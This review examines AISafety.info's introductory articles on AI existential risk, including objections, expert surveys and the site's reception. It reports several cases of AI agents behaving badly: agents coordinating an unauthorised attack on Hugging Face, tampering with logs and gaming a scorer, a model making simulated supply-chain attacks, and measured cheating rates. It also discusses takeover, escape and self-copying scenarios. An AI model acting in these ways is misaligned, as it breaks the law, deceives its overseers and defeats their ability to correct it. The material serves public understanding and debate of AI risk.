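The ninth article argues that an AI takeover would be worse than a pandemic or even a nuclear war. Those would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, but after a takeover the adversary would still be there. AISafety.info describes two routes to extinction. The AI may kill people because they are a threat, since they could, for instance, build a rival AI. Or it may make human life impossible as a side effect of capturing all the sun's energy, changing the atmosphere or using the Earth's surface for building materials. The short introduction compares the first route to farmers exterminating pests, and the second to *Homo sapiens* crowding out other hominids.

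The writers half admit a weakness in the first route, which is that people may no longer be a threat late in a takeover. They answer that killing people would then be extremely easy, but that doesn't give the AI a reason to do it. If the AI would lose almost nothing by either killing people or sparing them, a very slight preference decides the matter, so the argument again depends on the AI's goals. The second route doesn't have this problem, because an AI that wants all the available energy would have to give some up to leave people their share.

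Permanent control also requires a long-lasting goal. The stamp-collecting device described earlier counts stamps at the end of one year and has no reason to rule the world after that, though any deaths it caused would be permanent. An AI might also lose control to other AI systems or change its goals over time, but people would not necessarily regain control in either case. The site's case for permanence is therefore strongest for extinction and less certain if people survive under AI rule. The site argues that life under AI rule would probably be much worse than we could have hoped for, because an AI would have no reason to promote joy unless doing so served its goals.

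### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR and found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reported that about 1,200 agents used the board. The agents were trying to make the scoring program accept cheated answers, and their efforts included attempts to tamper with logs.

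The incident supports the claim that people will build agents and part of the claim about goals. Like the boat in *Coast Runners*, the agents pursued the score instead of what their developers wanted. It is also some evidence for instrumental convergence, because the agents used concealment and unauthorised access for an ordinary, limited task. That should worry anyone who was reassured by the milk example. But the agents showed no sign of seeking lasting control, and at least one refused to join in because it judged the attack malicious, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*. The incident provides very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would win or whether the loss would be permanent.

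The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports another case, in which this OpenAI model made unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The British institute had switched off the filters designed to block such attacks, and all the actions were simulated.

Other results are more encouraging. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the newest OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This range suggests that developers' choices make a large difference, which counts against the idea that training produces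 more or less arbitrary behaviour. However, InternetUA also reports an Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

The low rates are consistent with the site's claim about goals. The writers accept that companies mostly manage to control the behaviour they can observe, but they worry about systems too capable for people to check. An AI would rarely cheat on such a test whether it had adopted its developers' goals or had merely learned when cheating gets noticed.

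## How does the site answer doubters, what does it ask of readers, and how has it been received?

Most doubters object to the whole idea of AI as an existential risk rather than disputing cheating rates, and AISafety.info has short pages that answer the common objections. Another page, *What are some arguments why AI safety might be less important?*, collects counterarguments. The site links to it near the top of a reading list of more than a hundred works, most of which take the risk seriously.

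### Evil robots, off switches and rivals

AISafety.info's *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* responds to people who think the worry comes from science fiction. It answers that the danger is an AI that pursues its goals competently and is indifferent to people, much as people kill insects without hating them. It admits that its scenarios have "some vague similarities" to science fiction films, since an AI might become much smarter in a short time, start acting on its own, or behave well until it sees a chance to seize power. But it argues that none of this requires consciousness, and that even running a model in a loop to make it an agent wouldn't obviously give it experience.

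That answers the film version of the objection well. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a better objection in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They grant that AI brings plenty of risks, including economic disruption and weapons, but ask why it would want to take over the world. They argue that people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and that AI has no such history. The site's reply is instrumental convergence, so it has all the weaknesses of that argument.

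Another common suggestion is to switch the AI off. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* asks the reader to imagine a parent who doesn't care about their own life. The parent would still fight off a killer, because a dead parent can't protect a child. Peelie had the same kind of reason to stay switched on. A capable AI might copy itself, escape through the internet or hide its intentions. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. According to the article, it isn't clear how to make a goal-directed AI corrigible even in simple cases.

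A footnote adds that some modern language models are arguably corrigible already. This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because companies build their agents from those models. If the models do accept correction, developers only have to keep them obedient as they become more capable, rather than invent an obedient system. That may still be very hard, and the writers don't discuss it. An off switch is also useful only if somebody notices in time that they should press it, and OpenAI's agents spent several days coordinating their attack on Hugging Face.

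People could also restrict what AI is allowed to do. The short introduction answers that a company that waits may fall behind its competitors, and that companies expect agents to earn far more than tools. This is a good reason to doubt that companies will restrict themselves, but it doesn't show that governments couldn't force them to.

Others hope that rival AIs would restrain each other. The short introduction treats rivalry mainly as a cause of haste. On the race between nations, AISafety.info argues that a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, including its creators, regardless of who else had the technology. This assumes that the first such system could beat the others. Tarsney found that the usual argument for power-seeking would be much less useful if several systems were about equally strong. But a balance between AIs might not protect people, since the AIs could make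 deals that harm us. The Hugging Face attack shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate against the rules, though those agents all belonged to one company and so weren't rivals.

### Is the alarm hype?

The linguist Emily Bender (2024) argues in *"AI safety" is AI hype* that talk of AI safety is another way to hype the technology, and that it distracts policymakers. Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* with the cigarette companies of the 1950s, which responded to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies defend themselves by flooding public debate with possible future risks.

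*Experts are highly concerned*, the site's twelfth article, replies in a few sentences. It calls the charge "an extraordinary claim" because companies rarely find it useful to say that their products could do huge harm. It says the more obvious explanation is that the executives believe what they are saying.

This is a good answer to the charge that executives are lying. A quotation from Sam Altman in the article supports it. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and had any AI to sell, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The writers also note that Altman has said less about the dangers recently, which would be odd if talking about them were good advertising.

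But Kayser-Bril's charge doesn't depend on anyone lying. Even a sincere executive benefits if lawmakers spend their time on future catastrophes and leave existing products alone, and the article doesn't address this. A better reply is that people in the industry disagree. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has argued publicly against the focus on existential risk. A warning can also be true even when it benefits the people giving it, so their motives tell us little about the risk.

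### Present harms and future benefits

*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* lists Clegg and the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell as critics who have argued, among other things, that the subject distracts from pressing current problems. AISafety.info's tenth article, *Advanced AI is a big deal even if we don't lose control*, reads like a reply to them. The writers mention artists who find it harder to get work, criminals who might design bioweapons "at the press of a button", and governments that might use AI to make totalitarianism permanent. They add that if AI systems became conscious, we would have to decide how to treat them. They say "there isn't just one 'real problem with AI'" and that all of these problems can be real at once.

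That is true, but the critics' complaint is about attention and money, and real problems can compete for those. To answer it, the article would need evidence that concern about extinction doesn't reduce concern about other harms, or an argument that extinction deserves priority, and it has neither. A reader worried about artists' jobs first reads that loss of control is the site's main concern, and then finds one sentence acknowledging their worry.

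AISafety.info has a better answer for people who think the risk matters only to those who care about the far future. *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term* cites surveys that give a better than even chance of general AI before 2060, when most people alive today should still be living. Anyone who cares about their own future therefore has a reason to be interested in the risk.

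The eleventh article, *If we get things right, AI could have huge benefits*, separates benefits the writers confidently expect from more speculative ones. The first group includes better medicine and energy, and robots that do much of our manual labour. The second includes an end to disease, a cure for ageing and the colonisation of the galaxy. AISafety.info's *What are the potential benefits of advanced AI?* adds that many people who work on existential safety do so because they want these benefits. The writers see no contradiction between great risks and great benefits, since both follow from AI becoming extremely powerful.

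There isn't one, but the benefits are also a reason to hurry, and neither text weighs the cost of waiting. A rough calculation shows what is at stake. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that safe AI would end all death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost about 60 million lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

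60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The threshold is lower if the benefits are smaller. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 10% or more could accept a one-year delay without appealing to future generations, provided that people used the year well enough to remove a small part of the risk, but someone who puts the risk at 0.5% could not.

### How worried are the experts?

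The twelfth article is for readers who want to know whether people with technical knowledge take the argument seriously. It begins with a one-sentence open letter from May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The founders of all the main companies at the frontier signed it. The article then gives several estimates:

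| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% | robots annihilating humanity, in 5 to 10 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | over 50%, adjusted to 10–20% | existential risk |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI turning out catastrophic |
| Researchers who specialise in alignment and existential risk | 30% (median) | existential disaster from misaligned AI |

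The numbers are less alike than they look because they are estimates of different things. Amodei's catastrophe could include a war or an attack in which the AI did what people told it to, which the site excludes from its subject. Hinton's lower figure also partly reflects other people's opinions, because he adjusted it to account for their disagreement with him. This is sensible, but if many experts do it, their agreement becomes weaker evidence.

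The 30% comes from a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI. He wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Someone could give a high answer while expecting humanity to survive. The people he asked had also chosen to work on the problem, presumably often because they already thought it serious. The writers say that these researchers specialise in the risk, but not how few answered.

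Surveys of AI researchers in general give lower figures. *New AI risk intro from Vox*, a forum post about a news article, reports that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the effects of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", while 25% put the chance at zero. In the group's larger 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, the median answer was 5%. That question covers any cause, including misuse, so comparing the result directly with Bensinger's 30% would be misleading. Still, the typical AI researcher seems to be much less worried than the typical specialist.

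The article concedes that "many also disagree" and names LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI scientist, but gives none of their reasons. It concludes that worrying about existential risk is "now a very mainstream position", and the 48% supports that. The short introduction makes the stronger claim of a "growing consensus among experts", which is hard to reconcile with a quarter of respondents answering zero.

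### Is there a plan?

The last part of the long introduction argues that humanity "doesn't have a real plan". The short introduction says, more carefully, that there is no widely accepted plan and that the people in power aren't seriously considering the proposals that might reconcile the different camps. It also says that many employees of AI companies would like everyone to slow down together but have no way to arrange it.

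AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) describes documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that look like plans and all take the same approach. Each company tests its models for dangerous capabilities during development and adds safeguards if it finds any. This approach depends on the tests finding the danger and on the safeguards working against a system that may be trying to get around them.

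Outside reviewers have found AI companies' safety plans lacking. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, regularly publishes report cards on the companies. Euronews (2025) reported that independent analysts who studied the December edition said none of the eight companies had a testable plan for keeping highly capable AI under human control. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the next summer's edition, and that existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. That report card credited the companies for research into how models work and for monitoring their reasoning, but judged these measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping control.

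The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI, so it isn't a neutral judge. The reviewers also relied largely on public information, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, so a company with a good private plan could have received a bad grade. But a secret plan would do little to reassure the public, and the site's claim holds up if "real plan" means one that outsiders can check.

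### What readers can do

The team built its "How can I help?" pages in 2023. AI risk was in the news, and the organisations that gave people advice were getting overwhelmed, as AISafety.info's *How can I help?” FAQ* explains. AISafety.info's *What are some simple things I can do* is for people who can't make major changes to their lives. It suggests that they:

- take an online course, such as AI Safety Fundamentals, or read Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*
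- join a local group, Miles's Discord server or a discussion on LessWrong
- go to a conference run by effective altruists, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good
- give money to AI safety projects
- help to write and edit the site
- write to local politicians about policies to reduce the risk
- join a protest group such as PauseAI.

For people with more time, AISafety.info recommends free calls with AI Safety Quest and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, as well as monthly calls where volunteers find projects to join. Much of this brings people into the AI safety community, and the benefit comes later, if at all. The list of simple actions also doesn't show which are most useful, so a reader with one free evening can't tell whether to spend it on a letter or a podcast.

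The last two suggestions on the list test the site's aim not to advocate any particular policy. Writing to politicians is consistent with that aim, because the suggestion leaves the policy open. Recommending PauseAI is harder to reconcile with it, since the group's name states a policy and the list recommends no group that opposes a pause. The short introduction is more careful. It attributes to "a growing group of people" the view that slowing or stopping AI development is a necessary first step, and adds that nobody could currently enforce a pause across companies and countries. But it leaves out the arguments that a pause would be a mistake, such as that it would delay cures. On the whole, the site is neutral about the details of policy but clearly favours more caution.

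### What readers made of it

The comments on the 2023 soft launch were friendly and mostly practical. One reader tried to read the opening answer as a complete beginner and got stuck on the first sentence, which said that AI systems were becoming "increasingly capable". "Capable of what?" the reader asked. "What kind of systems?" The same reader found the glossary distracting because it underlined every occurrence of a term. Another complained that the page filled up with open answers that were hard to close. The team agreed with most of this and said it already planned to change the layout. By then it had a more sober design for the main site, and AISafety.info's *New Distillations 3* (2023) calls Stampy the site's "more playful clone".

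When the team asked for comments on the two introductions in 2025, it expected a few thousand to tens of thousands of views. One commenter recommended collapsible sections. People have many different objections, the commenter argued, so an article that answers them all is too long to finish, but one that skips a reader's favourite objection won't persuade that reader. A collapsed section with a title shows that an answer exists without making everyone read it. When the team asked whether links would work as well, the commenter thought they would interrupt the reading more, but admitted not having had time to review the articles. The advice was still good, because some readers need another two paragraphs on a passage like the reply to the hype charge, while others don't need any more.

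The LessWrong copies of the first six long-form articles attracted little interest. In the site's *AI Alignment Intro Materials*, they have 10 to 23 points each and three comments in total. A 2023 introduction by Michael Tontchev has 84 points and eight comments. But most LessWrong readers already know the argument, so these scores are weak evidence of how the articles affect the general public.

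People who share the site's concern send beginners there. PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* refers readers to the site's answers to objections, and two forum posts, *How can average people contribute to AI safety?* and *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI*, recommend the site as a place to start learning. *Media channels*, a directory from the same community, calls Miles's channel the most popular in AI safety education. Dalcol's thread on the stamp collector, described earlier, is a rare hostile response to one of Miles's own explanations. Bender and Kayser-Bril criticise the industry and the wider debate, not this site.

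*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, argues that a story in which everyone dies leaves people feeling powerless, because there is nobody to rescue and nothing for them to do. This criticism from inside the field is general, but it fits the site closely, because the short introduction mentions human extinction in its subtitle. The post cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking about extinction more. The fall could have other causes, such as people getting used to AI at work. The post also gives a counterexample in ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, which persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public by warning of catastrophe.
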